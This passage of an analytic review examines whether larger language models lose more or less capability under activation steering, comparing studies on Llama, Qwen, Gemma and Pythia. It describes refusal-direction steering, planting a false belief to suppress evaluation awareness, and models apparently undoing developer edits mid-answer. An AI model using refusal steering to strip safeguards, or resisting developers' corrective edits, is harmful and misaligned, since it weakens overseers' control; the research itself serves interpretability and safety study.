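One score fell from 64.1% to 46.3% and the other from 85.5% to 73.4%. Because the starting scores are so different, subtraction is only one of several reasonable ways to compare the losses. The table gives the loss on four scales, for Auto Steer alone and for Auto Steer with the description in the prompt.

| Scale | 8B, Auto Steer | 70B, Auto Steer | 8B, both | 70B, both |
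|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points lost | 17.8 | 12.1 | 11.2 | 6.5 |
| Share of above-chance accuracy lost | 46% | 20% | 29% | 11% |
| Error rate multiplied by | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Fall in log-odds | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.46 | 0.45 |

Random guessing scores 25%, so the 8B model started 39.1 points above chance and lost 17.8 of them, or 46%. The 70B model lost 12.1 of its 60.5 points, or 20%. But the error rate rose proportionally more for the 70B model, from 14.5% to 26.6%, than for the 8B model, from 35.9% to 53.7%.

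The log-odds of a score p are ln(p/(1 − p)), where p/(1 − p) is the number of right answers per wrong one. Auto Steer lowered that number from 1.79 to 0.86 at 8B and from 5.90 to 2.76 at 70B. It was roughly halved both times, and the logarithm turns equal ratios into equal differences:

8B: ln(0.641/0.359) − ln(0.463/0.537) ≈ 0.73

70B: ln(0.855/0.145) − ln(0.734/0.266) ≈ 0.76

The larger model appears to withstand steering much better in percentage points and above-chance accuracy, slightly worse in error growth, and equally well in log-odds. Which scale is fair depends on how steering impairs performance.

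If steering ruins a fixed fraction of a model's responses, regardless of the question, and the model guesses on those, then the share of above-chance accuracy it loses equals the fraction ruined. On this assumption, the larger model does withstand steering better. A ruined response with no answer tag scores zero, whereas a guess scores a quarter on average. If every ruined response lacked a tag, the fraction ruined would be 28% at 8B and 14% at 70B, still a two-to-one gap.

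If steering instead makes every question somewhat harder, so that the model first loses the answers it only just got right, log-odds is the more natural scale. The 70B model gets most MMLU questions right, many of them probably by a wide margin, so an equal loss of ability lowers its score by fewer points. If its log-odds had fallen by as much as the 8B model's, it would have scored 74.0%, close to the 73.4% that Sprejer and colleagues measured. If it had lost the same share of its above-chance accuracy as the 8B model, it would have scored 58.0%.

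The average scores can't show whether steering ruins some responses at random or reduces the model's ability in general. Comparing individual answers could help distinguish the two, because random failures would affect easy and hard questions equally, while a general loss of ability would mostly affect the hard ones. Some of the damage at 8B does look like ruined responses, since the median coherence score under Auto Steer was about 2 out of 5. The near-equality in log-odds is also uncertain. With 171 questions, the log-odds of each score have a standard error of about 0.15 to 0.22, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference between the model sizes.

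### Cost per unit of behaviour

A model can also keep its score because steering changed its behaviour less. Auto Steer raised the behaviour rating by 0.56 points at 8B and 0.48 at 70B, so the larger model, which lost less accuracy, also changed a little less. Accuracy fell by 32 percentage points per rating point gained at 8B and 25 at 70B, so adjusting for the behaviour change narrows the gap but doesn't close it. Measured in log-odds, the larger model lost more accuracy per rating point, 1.6 against 1.3 at 8B.

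When the team combined Auto Steer with prompting, the 8B model lost less accuracy per point of behaviour gained, even with the loss measured in percentage points. It gained 1.08 points of behaviour and lost 11.2 percentage points of accuracy, a loss of about 10 for each point gained. The 70B model gained only 0.24 and lost 6.5, a loss of about 27 for each point gained. The 70B ratio is unstable because the gain is so small, but the comparison shows that accuracy loss alone is a poor basis for ranking the two sizes.

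The requested behaviour mattered more than the size of the model. Under Auto Steer, the 8B model still scored about 61% when steered to be concise, diplomatic or persuasive, but steering it to be educational lowered its accuracy from 66.1% to 24.7%, about what guessing would give. The 70B model still scored 62.0% when steered to be educational, but only 36.3% when steered to be motivational, about 49 points below its average control score. That drop is larger than the 8B model's 41-point drop, but it isn't visible in the 70B model's average.

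Sprejer and colleagues used only Auto Steer's default strength and acknowledge that this could explain the difference between the two models. Results at one strength cannot show whether the larger model has a wider range of usable strengths or received a weaker edit. Repeating the test at other strengths has become harder because Goodfire deprecated its SAE demo interface and API, according to a February 2026 update to its *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*.

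The way Auto Steer picks features may also have added to the damage. In *Mind the Coherence Gap*, a forum post about Auto Steer on Llama models, a method that used a language model to help choose features beat Auto Steer on both behaviour and coherence on the largest model tested. Some of the damage at 70B may therefore come from a poor choice of features rather than the model's size.

### Rotating activations instead of adding to them

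Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, provide separate support for the view using a method that has no coefficient. They choose a plane containing the behaviour direction b₁ and a second direction b₂ at right angles to it, both of length 1. If p is the part of the activation h that lies in this plane, the edit turns p to a chosen angle θ without changing its length:

h' = h − p + |p|(cos θ · b₁ + sin θ · b₂)

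In the earlier example, the token (1, 3, 2) has components of 3 along b₁ = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and 2 along b₂ = (0, 0, 1), so its projection p onto the plane has length √13, or about 3.6. Rotating p to 180° from b₁ changes the token to (−2.96, −2.28, 0) but preserves its length. The edit therefore can't make an activation abnormally long, as a large steering coefficient can, although its effect depends on how much of the activation lies in the plane.

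Vu and Nguyen used a refusal direction to steer models from 3B to 14B throughout their layers, testing angles every 10 degrees around a circle. The models of 7B and above wrote coherently at every angle, but the two 3B models often did not. Llama 3.2 3B refused English requests in a random mix of languages, and Qwen2.5 3B refused them mostly in Chinese.

For benchmarks, Vu and Nguyen used a gentler version of steering that edits only activations with a positive component along the behaviour direction. Most models stayed close to their unsteered scores on six tests of 100 questions each, and sometimes exceeded them, but Qwen2.5 3B scored lower on all six at steering angles between 160° and 280°. Vu and Nguyen suggest that smaller models have to pack features more tightly, so a plane chosen for refusal is more likely to overlap with other features. Some of the drop on GSM8K was due to formatting,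 because the model often found the right answer but presented it in the wrong form.

This is decent evidence that 3B models are more fragile than models of 7B or more, at least in their writing. The benchmark evidence comes from only one model. The evidence also concerns the bottom of the size range, where a shortage of capacity is most plausible, so a difference between 3B and 7B may not continue up to 70B.

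Training can produce a similar difference between models of the same size. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports MMLU losses of at most 2.25 points in 11 models across the strengths used for its main experiments. Over a wider range of strengths, the base version of Qwen2.5 7B lost up to 5.2 points, while the instruction-tuned version stayed within 0.25 points of its unsteered score. Sprejer and colleagues compared Llama models from different releases, 3.1 and 3.3, so post-training may account for some of the difference they found.

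### Why a larger model might be sturdier

Hao and colleagues did not test their explanation, but Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, found something that could underlie it. They recorded the residual stream at the last token of two prompts, giving activations A and B. They then ran the model on the first prompt with A replaced by a blend,

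A + α(B − A)

and measured how far the output moved as α rose from 0 to 1. If the output moved steadily, it would be halfway there at α = 0.5. With unrelated prompts it hardly moved at first, then jumped, then settled again. Janiak and colleagues call the flat stretches stable regions. Across 1,000 pairs of prompts and models from 0.5B to 7B, the jump was steeper in larger models.

Small edits inside a stable region do little harm, which would help a model keep its benchmark scores under mild steering. But a steeper jump means that the output changes abruptly once an edit crosses a boundary. Larger models would therefore have a wider range of usable steering strengths only if their boundaries lay further away, and Janiak and colleagues did not measure how region size changes with model size. Their results also do not match the 70B curve that Hao and colleagues found, which declined more gradually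 than the 8B curve, though averaging over many traits could hide sudden drops in individual ones.

The experiment also differs from ordinary steering. Janiak and colleagues mostly edited the residual stream after the first layer. In the one model where they compared layers, the jump was sharper there than after the seventh layer. They saw similar regions in several other model families but not in Gemma.

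A larger model might also recover after steering has disrupted its answer. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain everyday tasks while amplifying an unrelated SAE feature. One such feature made Llama 3.3 70B answer a question about probability by discussing body positions. Partway through, the model wrote that it had made a mistake, then started again. Its second attempt was mostly on topic.

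Under steering, Llama 3.3 70B restarted and improved its answer in 3.8% of responses, compared with under 1% in four smaller models. McKenzie and colleagues set the steering strength separately for each feature so that first attempts averaged 30 points out of 100, which makes the comparison fairer than using equal coefficients. None of the models restarted in 7,892 trials without steering, so steering triggered the restarts.

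The trend with size is less clear. Gemma 2 27B has more than three times as many parameters as Llama 3.1 8B but also stayed below 1%, and McKenzie and colleagues say they cannot separate the effects of scale, architecture and training. They steered the 70B model at 41% of its depth and Llama 3.1 8B at 59%, leaving the larger model proportionally more layers in which to recover. They also counted a restart only when the output explicitly marked it, so they would have missed cases where a smaller model drifted back to the topic without such a marker.

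Recovery is too rare to explain much of the difference in accuracy. Even if Llama 3.3 70B recovered at the same rate on MMLU, and every recovery turned a wrong answer into a right one, it would gain only 3.8 points. Recovery was also most common at a strength slightly below the one the team had set for its main test, and stronger edits made the text too repetitive for the model to correct itself.

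Instructing the 70B model to stop and get back on track when it went off-topic raised its rate of successful recovery from 3.8% to 14.8%. This might help a model resist tampering, but McKenzie and colleagues point out that the model cannot distinguish harmful edits from helpful ones. If larger models do recover more often, they may keep their benchmark scores partly by undoing the behaviour change the developer wanted.

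## The case that larger models leave less room for steering

If a larger model undoes part of an edit, a developer has to push harder to get the same change in behaviour, and a harder push does more damage. Carried far enough, this reasoning implies that steering will stop working altogether in large enough models. The argument depends on three claims:

1. Larger models need a stronger push before their behaviour changes.
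2. A model's capabilities fall as the push grows.
3. The strength at which capabilities collapse rises more slowly with size than the strength needed to change behaviour.

The argument depends on the last claim. Suppose a small model changes its behaviour at a steering strength of 2 and breaks down at 6. If a larger model changes at 4 and breaks down at 12, the developer has to steer harder but has proportionally as much room. If the larger model instead breaks down at 7, the usable range is narrower, and if it breaks down before 4, there is no usable range.

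There is good evidence that stronger steering does more damage. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) steered Gemma 2 2B with vectors for 27 concepts and measured the KL divergence on unrelated prompts. The divergence increased with vector length, with a rank correlation of 0.96. Steering too strongly can also weaken the intended behaviour. Across 50 behaviours, *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (2025) found that trait expression rose with the steering coefficient up to a point and then fell.

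The other two claims have much less evidence. The main evidence that larger models need stronger steering comes from Ali and colleagues' work on Llama 2, and the main evidence that the usable range of steering strengths narrows comes from an informal experiment on Gemma 3.

### Refusal in Llama 2 from 7B to 70B

Ali and colleagues built refusal vectors for the 7B, 13B and 70B chat models from questions with two answers, one refusing a harmful request and the other complying. They added or subtracted the vector at one layer at a time, tried every layer, and recorded how much the probability of the refusing answer changed. Steering worked best at about 40% of the way through each model. The largest change shrank as the models grew, and the team fitted a curve to it:

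y = 0.081 + 2.4e^(−0.42x)

Here y is the largest change and x is the model size in billions of parameters. The curve gives these values:

7B: 0.081 + 2.4 × 0.053 ≈ 0.21

13B: 0.081 + 2.4 × 0.0043 ≈ 0.09

70B: 0.081 + almost nothing ≈ 0.081

The formula has three parameters (0.081, 2.4 and 0.42), which the team fitted to three models. A curve this flexible can pass through almost any three points that fall steeply and then level off, so a close match is no evidence that the decline is exponential. Testing the exponential form would require at least a fourth model.

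Extrapolating from the curve is even riskier. The exponential term is almost zero by 70B, so the curve gives 0.081 for every larger model. That floor is little more than the 70B result applied to larger models, and a curve that kept falling slowly could fit the same three models. For a 1B model, the formula gives a change of 1.66, but a probability can't change by more than 1.

Taken literally, the fit also gives little support to the view that steering will stop working. About nine tenths of the fitted decline occurs between 7B and 13B, and the fit predicts that steering would be as effective at 700B as at 70B.

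Ali and colleagues suspect that larger models "drown out" the vector because more computation follows the edit. Steering at 40% depth leaves about 19 later layers in the 7B model, 24 in the 13B model and 48 in the 70B model. Most of the decline comes between 7B and 13B, where the models gain only five later layers, rather than between 13B and 70B, where they gain 24. This suggests that the number of later layers isn't the main cause.

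The experiment tested one behaviour at one steering strength, which had less effect in the larger models. It leaves open how much stronger the steering would have to be in those models, and whether they would still work at that strength. The team ran no capability benchmark. For a later experiment, they suggest using a larger vector, or adding the same vector at several layers, while monitoring capability loss.

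However, Ali and colleagues take one of their smaller findings as a sign that developers could steer larger models more precisely. The best layer for adding the vector and the best layer for subtracting it were two layers apart at 7B, one apart at 13B and the same at 70B. Such small differences across three models are thin evidence for that.

### A false answer in Gemma 3

*Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, a 2026 forum post, tests more directly whether larger models leave less room for steering. The motivation was concern about evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, which researchers have suppressed in deployed models by steering. Suppressing it amounts to making a model believe something false, so the experiment steered Google's Gemma 3 models toward a wrong answer to a factual question.

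The question was what type of bird a caracara is, and the correct answer is a falcon. The author had Anthropic's Claude build a vector from the sentence "The caracara is a(n) owl" and the same sentence with "hawk", by taking the difference between the activations at the two birds' names. Claude then added the vector to models of several sizes at increasing strengths and counted the responses that contained "owl". To check capability, it gave the steered models five simple Python problems. The usable window was the range of strengths at which a model produced "owl" but could still write code.

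Small models were much easier to steer into giving the false answer. As steering strength increased, the larger models became incoherent before they gave that answer, so no strength made them give it coherently.

This design avoids the problem with comparing models at equal coefficients, because the units do not affect whether a model changes its answer before or after it breaks down. It is therefore one of the few direct tests of whether the breaking point rises as fast as the required steering strength as models get larger.

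The test also has only five problems, so one extra failure raises the failure rate by 20 percentage points. A model that solves each problem with a probability of 80% will fail at least one of the five about two times in three, even without steering. The plot shows the share of problems failed rather than the drop from the unsteered score, so the scoring would count against a small model that could not solve all five without steering. This makes the small models' wider windows harder to dismiss, but it also makes the width of any one window unreliable.

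A more serious problem is that the models may not all have associated caracaras, which are fairly obscure, with falcons. A small model without that association has no correct answer for steering to overcome. The vector was also poorly suited to models that had the association, because it was designed to push from "hawk" towards "owl", both wrong answers, and not to make "falcon" less likely.

The author then tried two more questions, one about geography and one about a planet, using vectors built from a wrong answer and the correct one, such as Sydney and Canberra. The window again narrowed with size. But this follow-up covered only the three smallest models, so it never tested the better-designed vectors on the models on which steering had failed completely.

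### Facts, layers and better methods

Steering worked worse than expected, which the author attributed mostly to the choice of task and possibly also to inexperience with steering. A clear, well-known fact may be harder to override than a vague inference such as "this is probably a test". The difference between model sizes worried the author, who nevertheless did not present the result as proof that steering fails in large models.

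The choice of task could explain that difference too. The author suspects that larger models recall facts through stronger circuits spread over more layers, which a single vector cannot easily override. If so, the experiment found a limit on planting false facts, which may not affect a developer who wants to make a model less sycophantic. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* supports the general point that success depends heavily on the kind of behaviour. Its 50 behaviours include personality traits, writing styles and impersonations of public figures, but not false answers to single factual questions, so it does not directly compare steering traits with overriding facts. The difficulty of overriding facts also cannot explain the Llama 2 results, because they concern refusal, which is a disposition.

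One commenter recommended steering at more layers and asking more varied questions. Testing only one layer can make a model look resistant to steering. Billa tried to make Gemma 2 2B replace London with Paris. The vector had no effect at layer 13 of 26, the usual middle-layer choice, but at layer 22 it made the model place Big Ben "in the heart of Paris".

Another commenter objected that adding a single vector is the crudest form of steering. Ordinary activations in a larger model may lie on a more complicated curved surface, so moving them in a straight line would soon produce activations unlike any the later layers received in training. A method that followed the surface might change the behaviour with less damage.

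Better methods exist, but there is limited evidence that they work as well in larger models. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on two models. Steering methods that learn their edit through training tended to give a better trade-off between effect and side effects than methods that simply compute a vector, but no steering method beat prompting. Two models are too few to tell whether the advantage of learned methods grows or shrinks with size.

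A third commenter had tested a learned method, still in development, on Gemma 3 models from 270M to 12B without finding a clear limit. The method, described in *AntiPaSTO* (2026), trains a small add-on that rotates and rescales activations in coordinates taken from the model's own weights. Its steering score was 38.7 at 270M, 31.2 at 1B and 43.9 at 12B, so the 12B model was at least as steerable as the small ones, in the same family that had resisted the owl vector. But the small models reached their scores with default settings, while the 12B score came after a search for better ones. Training was also less stable in larger models, and unlucky runs failed outright. The method scored 6.9 times as high as prompting at 1B but only 2.5 times as high at 12B, because prompting's score rose about fourfold over that range.

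The post's author accepted that better methods might help, but pointed out that safety would then depend on researchers continuing to find them. This claim is weaker than the one in the post's title and easier to defend, since other researchers have measured significant steering effects in models with up to 72B parameters.

### Self-repair

One reply explained resistance to steering as self-repair, in which later parts of a model compensate for damage to an earlier part. If self-repair is more thorough in larger models, it might also cancel more of a steering vector.

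Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured it by disabling attention heads, the separate units that make up a layer's attention part. They tracked the logit of the correct next word, which is the model's score for that word before it converts scores into probabilities. A head's direct effect is the amount that its own output adds to this score. Then

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

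Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the correct word's logit. Disabling it should lower the logit by 0.5, but the logit falls by only 0.2. Self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so later components have offset 60% of the expected drop.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found even more compensation when they disabled whole attention layers in a 7B model as it recalled facts. When the disabled layer was in the middle of the model, later components restored about 70% of the lost logit. Sometimes another attention layer contributed more than usual. In other cases, MLP layers that normally suppress the most likely word suppressed it less. The forum reply linked self-repair to dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, but McGrath and colleagues' model was trained without dropout, so self-repair can arise without it.

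These experiments remove something the model computed, whereas activation addition inserts a new vector, and this difference matters for at least one of the mechanisms. Before its final step, a model rescales the residual stream according to the stream's length. Disabling a head usually shortens the stream, so the rescaling amplifies whatever remains, including other evidence for the correct word. Rushing and Nanda estimate, very roughly, that this makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect. A large added vector usually lengthens the stream, so the same rescaling that helps offset ablation shrinks the model's own contribution, which can make the addition more harmful.

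Some MLP neurons partly cancel the output of earlier components, for example by subtracting 0.7 for every 1 that an earlier attention head adds. If a steering vector resembles that head's usual output, the same neurons may also cancel part of the vector.

*Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) provides more direct evidence of cancellation. It compares a model's residual stream with and without an injected vector, layer by layer. Over the later layers, the difference along the injected direction shrank roughly exponentially, and the edited stream again pointed in nearly the same direction as the unedited one. The shrinking difference shows that later layers removed part of the vector. The realignment alone would not show this, because later layers could have added so much to the stream that the vector barely affected its direction.

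If every layer removed the same fraction of the steering vector, deeper models would keep less of it. At a hypothetical rate of 2% per layer, 68% would remain after 19 layers and 38% after 48. But the rate may change with model size, and a deeper model that removed less per layer could keep just as much.

The measured evidence on size is indirect. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in models of several sizes and families, but it varied so much between heads, and even between words for the same head, that they warn against summarizing it with a single percentage. Finding it at many sizes also doesn't show that it grows with size. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) come closer to showing a trend in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*. They deleted layers or swapped neighbouring ones, and the models kept 72% to 95% of their prediction accuracy without retraining. Models with more layers were more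 robust, partly because one layer is 8% of a 12-layer model and only 2% of a 48-layer one.

McKenzie and colleagues studied a more visible kind of recovery, the restarts in Llama 3.3 70B. Their follow-up tests suggest that off-topic text is enough to trigger a restart, so restarts are not a special defence against steering. When they turned steering off and had the model continue off-topic answers it had begun under steering, it restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those restarts improved the answer. Leaving steering on made recovery less likely to succeed. In matched runs, the model restarted in only 2% to 3% of cases, and about half of those restarts helped.

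Even if larger models repair themselves better, the usable window won't necessarily narrow. A model that cancels part of the steering vector needs stronger steering, but it may also cancel part of the unwanted damage. Lad and colleagues' results fit this possibility, since their deeper models preserved accuracy. The window would narrow only if self-repair protected the targeted behaviour more than everything else, and none of these experiments compares the two.

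### More steerable concepts in larger Pythia models

Billa found that the effect of steering increased with model size across five Pythia models, from 160M to 6.9B parameters. The experiment used 23 pairs of concepts, such as hot and cold or metal and wood. For each pair, Billa built a difference-of-means vector, added it to prompts whose correct answer was one of the two words, and measured how much the probability of the other word rose.

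Billa also measured linear accessibility, which indicates how early in its layers a model produces its answer. The method applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer's activations and measures how often the correct word already ranks first. The table gives the average across concepts of the score at each concept's best layer, and Billa classed a concept as steerable if its own score was above 0.1.

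| Model size | Steerable concepts (of 23) | Average linear accessibility | Average rise in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 5 | 0.055 | 0.011 |
| 410M | 6 | 0.075 | 0.038 |
| 1B | 7 | 0.087 | 0.022 |
| 2.8B | 9 | 0.111 | 0.030 |
| 6.9B | 9 | 0.118 | 0.037 |

The number of steerable concepts rose from 5 in the smallest model to 9 in the largest, and the average effect of steering grew about 3.4 times, but neither rose steadily with size. The whole increase in average effect came between the smallest model and the 410M model, whose average of 0.038 was slightly above that of the 6.9B model. The effect then dipped and recovered as size increased further. The number of steerable concepts stopped rising at 2.8B.

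"Steerable" here also means that linear accessibility predicts steering will work, not that steering was observed to work. Accessibility predicted the effect of steering well in the 2.8B and 6.9B models, with a rank correlation of 0.86, but only moderately in the 160M model, at 0.42. A model that cannot complete a prompt correctly will score low on accessibility, so part of the rise in accessibility with size probably reflects larger models answering more prompts correctly.

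The Pythia results need not contradict those from Llama 2. The largest Pythia model that Billa tested is about the size of the smallest Llama 2 model, so steering could become more effective as models acquire the concepts, level off at a few billion parameters and then weaken. The results are harder to reconcile with the Gemma 3 test, which covers some of the same sizes and also pushed models towards wrong answers. But the two experiments measured different things. Billa recorded average rises of less than 4 percentage points in the probability of a single word, far too little to make a model state a falsehood. The Pythia comparison also lacked a capability benchmark, so it shows that the larger models responded at least as well to a vector, but not how much more strongly they could have been steered before their capabilities suffered.

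## The case that size trends come from the measuring procedure

The same steering coefficient can change one model strongly and another weakly, so an apparent difference between a small and a large model may reflect steering strength instead of size. The choice of layer and scoring method can also distort the comparison. Wu and colleagues make the fullest case for this view, but they measured how much steering changed a model's output, not how much it lowered benchmark scores, so their experiment is only indirect evidence about capability loss.

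### What a coefficient of 1 means

Relative strength puts edits to different models on a common scale:

relative strength = |α| × |v| / r

Wu and colleagues compared the length of the steering vector, |v|, with the average length of unsteered activations at the same layer, r, in five Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 14B. The ratio |v|/r ranged from 0.12 to 0.27 and did not rise or fall steadily with size.

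Suppose the residual stream has a length of 100 in both model A and model B, but the steering vector has a length of 12 in A and 27 in B. A coefficient of 1 gives a relative strength of 12% in A and 27% in B. To reach 20% in both, a researcher would need a coefficient of about 1.67 in A and 0.74 in B.

The ratio matters more than the vector's length because a transformer rescales the stream before each attention or MLP part processes it. *Leverage Is Not Reach* (2026) explains that this rescaling discards the stream's length and keeps its direction. If the added vector is at right angles to the activation, it turns the activation by an angle whose tangent is the relative strength. That angle is about 7° in A and 15° in B. Adding the vector of length 12 to a stream of length 1,000 would turn the stream by less than 1°.

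Differences between model families can be far larger. *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (2026) describes an edit that steered Qwen3 8B but changed only 13 of 1,624 answers in Gemma 3 4B, where a random vector changed 12. The difference between activations for two clinical categories was typically 18.1 long in the Qwen model and 666.6 in the Gemma model, so the edit was far too short to work in Gemma. An edit scaled to Gemma's own activations changed 118 answers. Anyone who used the same length in both models would have concluded that the smaller one was harder to steer.

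Size can't explain all such gaps. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026), one steering method needed coefficients more than 20 times smaller in Llama 3.2 3B than in Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 2 2B, although all three are small models.

Numerical precision may add to the problem. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) reports that a coefficient of 2 in a Llama model and 60 in a Qwen model gave the same relative strength and similar effects. It attributes the large Qwen coefficient to 4-bit rounding, which it says raised the length of the stream from about 50 to about 430. If so, a coefficient of 7 would have a relative strength of 14% at full precision and under 2% at 4 bits, and large models, which often run at low precision, would look harder to steer than they are. An increase this large is surprising, because rounded weights are supposed to approximate the originals. The precision check by Wu and colleagues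 can't confirm or rule out this explanation, because they compared 8 bits with 16 and held relative strength fixed.

Even within one model, the relative strength of a fixed coefficient varies by layer. In Gemma 2 2B, residual stream vectors get longer with depth, so the same coefficient is stronger relative to the stream in early layers. *Control Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that large coefficients lowered the model's MMLU scores in early layers, while later layers generally did better. Early edits also pass through more layers, so vector length may not fully explain the difference.

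### Other ways to equalize strength

Relative strength is one of several reasonable units. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) argues for using the length of the difference-of-means vector, the natural difference. In the model it studied, streams were 244 to 391 long and the vectors were 33 to 59 long, so an edit as long as the stream would have been about seven times the natural difference. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) instead uses how much a model's activations normally vary along the direction.

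Two edits can be equal in one of these units and unequal in the other. With a coefficient of 1, models A and B each receive exactly one natural difference, so the edits are already equal in that unit. Setting both to a relative strength of 20% gives A 1.67 natural differences and B only 0.74. The "uncorrected" procedure that Wu and colleagues criticize adds a difference-of-means vector with a fixed coefficient, so it also holds the number of natural differences constant.

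The natural difference is a sensible unit for measuring how much of a behaviour an edit supplies, but relative strength is probably better for predicting damage, because it measures how far the edit turns the activation away from what later layers would otherwise have received. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that equal relative strength does not guarantee an equal effect on a model's computation.

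### A trend that depends on the procedure

Wu and colleagues steered models towards concepts such as Paris. They built a difference-of-means vector for Paris from neutral sentences and sentences about the city, some of which described it without naming it. In the uncorrected procedure, they added this vector two thirds of the way through each model with a fixed coefficient and measured how much the probability of a Paris-related first token rose. The effect grew with each increase in model size from 0.6B to 14B, which looks like an ability that emerges with size.

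The corrected procedure differed in three ways:

1. **Strength.** They set the length of the added vector to a fraction of the stream's length.
2. **Score.** They measured how much steering raised the log-probability of the target words relative to control words, such as Paris words relative to Tokyo words. A concept passed only if its own vector raised this score, the control concept's vector lowered it and random vectors did neither.
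3. **Layer and strength.** They chose these from 15 combinations using some of their 24 concepts, then tested the choice on the others.

Steering still worked at every size, but the trend was no longer statistically significant. The effect rose by 0.31 per doubling of model size, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.11 to +0.73. An effect of 1 means that steering multiplied the odds of the target words, relative to the control words, by about 2.7.

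Over the roughly 4.5 doublings from 0.6B to 14B, the interval runs from a fall of 0.5 to a rise of 3.3, compared with an average effect of about 12. The experiment detected no trend, but it did not show that size is irrelevant, because a rise of 3.3 would be more than a quarter of the average effect. Wu and colleagues estimate that ruling out a slope of 0.3 would take three to four times as many concepts or models.

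Even this interval is too narrow for a general claim about size. The team calculated it by resampling concepts while keeping the same five models, whose effects were 9.4, 17.2, 6.9, 13.2 and 13.1 in order of size. Most of the changes from one model to the next are much larger than the fitted slope. Because each model is a separate training run, another series of the same sizes might show a different pattern. An ordinary regression on the five effects gives a similar slope, but its 95% interval runs from about −3.7 to +4.3, which is too wide to show whether the effect generally rises or falls with size.

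### Which correction removed the trend

Wu and colleagues say that correcting any one of the units, the score or the operating point removes the trend. They tested part of this claim by combining raw or relative strength with a fixed or selected operating point. None of the four combinations showed a significant trend. With raw strength and a fixed layer and coefficient, the slope was +0.22, with an interval from −0.02 to +0.62. With both corrections, relative strength and a selected operating point, it was +0.31, with an interval from −2.87 to +4.05. This second interval is much wider than the one in the main analysis. Wu and colleagues attribute the extra width to using three test prompts per concept instead of six.

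All four combinations used the corrected score, so they suggest that changing the score was enough to remove the significant trend. They give no evidence that correcting the units or the operating point alone would have been enough. The slope was slightly steeper with those two corrections than without them, but the combination with neither came closest to a significant rise because its interval was much narrower.

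This weakens the claim that unequal strengths created the trend, and makes the score a more likely cause. The same change in odds can produce very different changes in probability. Suppose steering multiplies the odds of "Paris" by 20 in two models. If the word starts with a probability of 0.01% in one, it rises to about 0.2%. If it starts at 1% in the other, it rises to about 17%. The odds change by the same factor in both models, but the gain in probability is roughly 80 times larger in the second. A larger model that gave the target word a higher probability before steering could look more steerable for this reason alone, though Wu and colleagues do not report whether that happened here.

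The fixed layer also mattered. When a vector with the same norm as the residual stream was added two thirds of the way through the model, the share of concepts that passed was 0.50, 0.88, 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25, from the smallest Qwen3 model to the largest. With selected settings, the shares were 0.71, 1.00, 0.79, 0.79 and 0.75. The fixed-layer results could easily be mistaken for a collapse in larger models. Some of their unevenness may be due to chance, because the initial analysis used only eight concepts, so each one moved the share by 12.5 percentage points.

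Every Qwen3 model did best when steered at about 80% of its depth, so the best relative depth did not change with size. The hand-picked layer was too early by about the same amount in all of them. The true optimum could be even later, because 80% was the deepest option in the main search.

### Steering effects up to 72B

Wu and colleagues also tested 12 other models, for a total of 17 from five families. The table shows how steering affected the target words. Each model's steering layer and strength were chosen using other concepts.

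| Family | Models up to 14B | Models of 24B and above |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.6B: 9.4; 1.7B: 17.2; 4B: 6.9; 8B: 13.2; 14B: 13.1 | 32B: 4.9; 72B: 7.1 |
| Llama | 1B: 11.0; 3B: 13.1; 8B: 11.0 | 70B: 4.5 |
| Gemma | 9B: 21.0 | 27B: 22.9 |
| Phi | 3.8B: 29.4; 14B: 17.8 | |
| Mistral | 8B: 7.0 | 24B: 5.5 |

Steering had a clearly positive effect in all five large models. The lower end of the 95% interval was 2.7 in Qwen3 32B, 3.0 in Llama 3.1 70B, 4.5 in Mistral Small 24B, 6.0 in Qwen2.5 72B and 18.5 in Gemma 2 27B. This is good evidence against the idea that larger models stop responding to steering.

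The measured effect was smaller in the largest models, falling from 13.1 to 4.9 between Qwen3 14B and 32B and from 11.0 to 4.5 between Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. Wu and colleagues draw no trend from these drops because they searched only six settings in the large models, instead of 15. Their caution is reasonable, but the smaller search included the 80% layer, which worked best in all the smaller Qwen3 models, so a badly chosen layer is an unlikely explanation. The search left out the weakest strength, which may have mattered because moderate edits tended to work best. Adding the 32B result to the five smaller Qwen3 models changes the fitted slope from about +0.3 to −0.7 per doubling of model size, so the finding of a flat trend depends on leaving out the 32B model.

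### What follows for capability cost

Wu and colleagues ran no capability benchmark on their steered models. Two models could respond equally to a Paris vector while one lost far more of its MMLU score, so a similar steering effect across model sizes does not imply a similar loss in capability.

Many of the strengths tested may also have been too high for ordinary use. In one demonstration, Llama 3.1 8B wrote a fluent story set in Paris at a relative strength of 20%, but at 35% it mostly repeated "Parisian" and "Paris". The main search started at 25%, and the search for the large models started at 50%. A model that can only repeat "Paris" may still do well on a score that compares Paris words with Tokyo words. The range of strengths that keeps text fluent differs between concepts, so some of these settings may have been usable. But the positive effects at 24B to 72B don't show that those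 models could be steered and remain usable.

The argument about units applies more directly to capability loss, because the loss depends on steering strength. Taimeskhanov and colleagues derived this relationship for a simplified model and tested it in 11 real ones. They measured cross-entropy, a model's average error in predicting the next token of ordinary text. The error rises with the square of the coefficient for small edits and levels off for very large ones, because the steering vector then determines the output regardless of the prompt.

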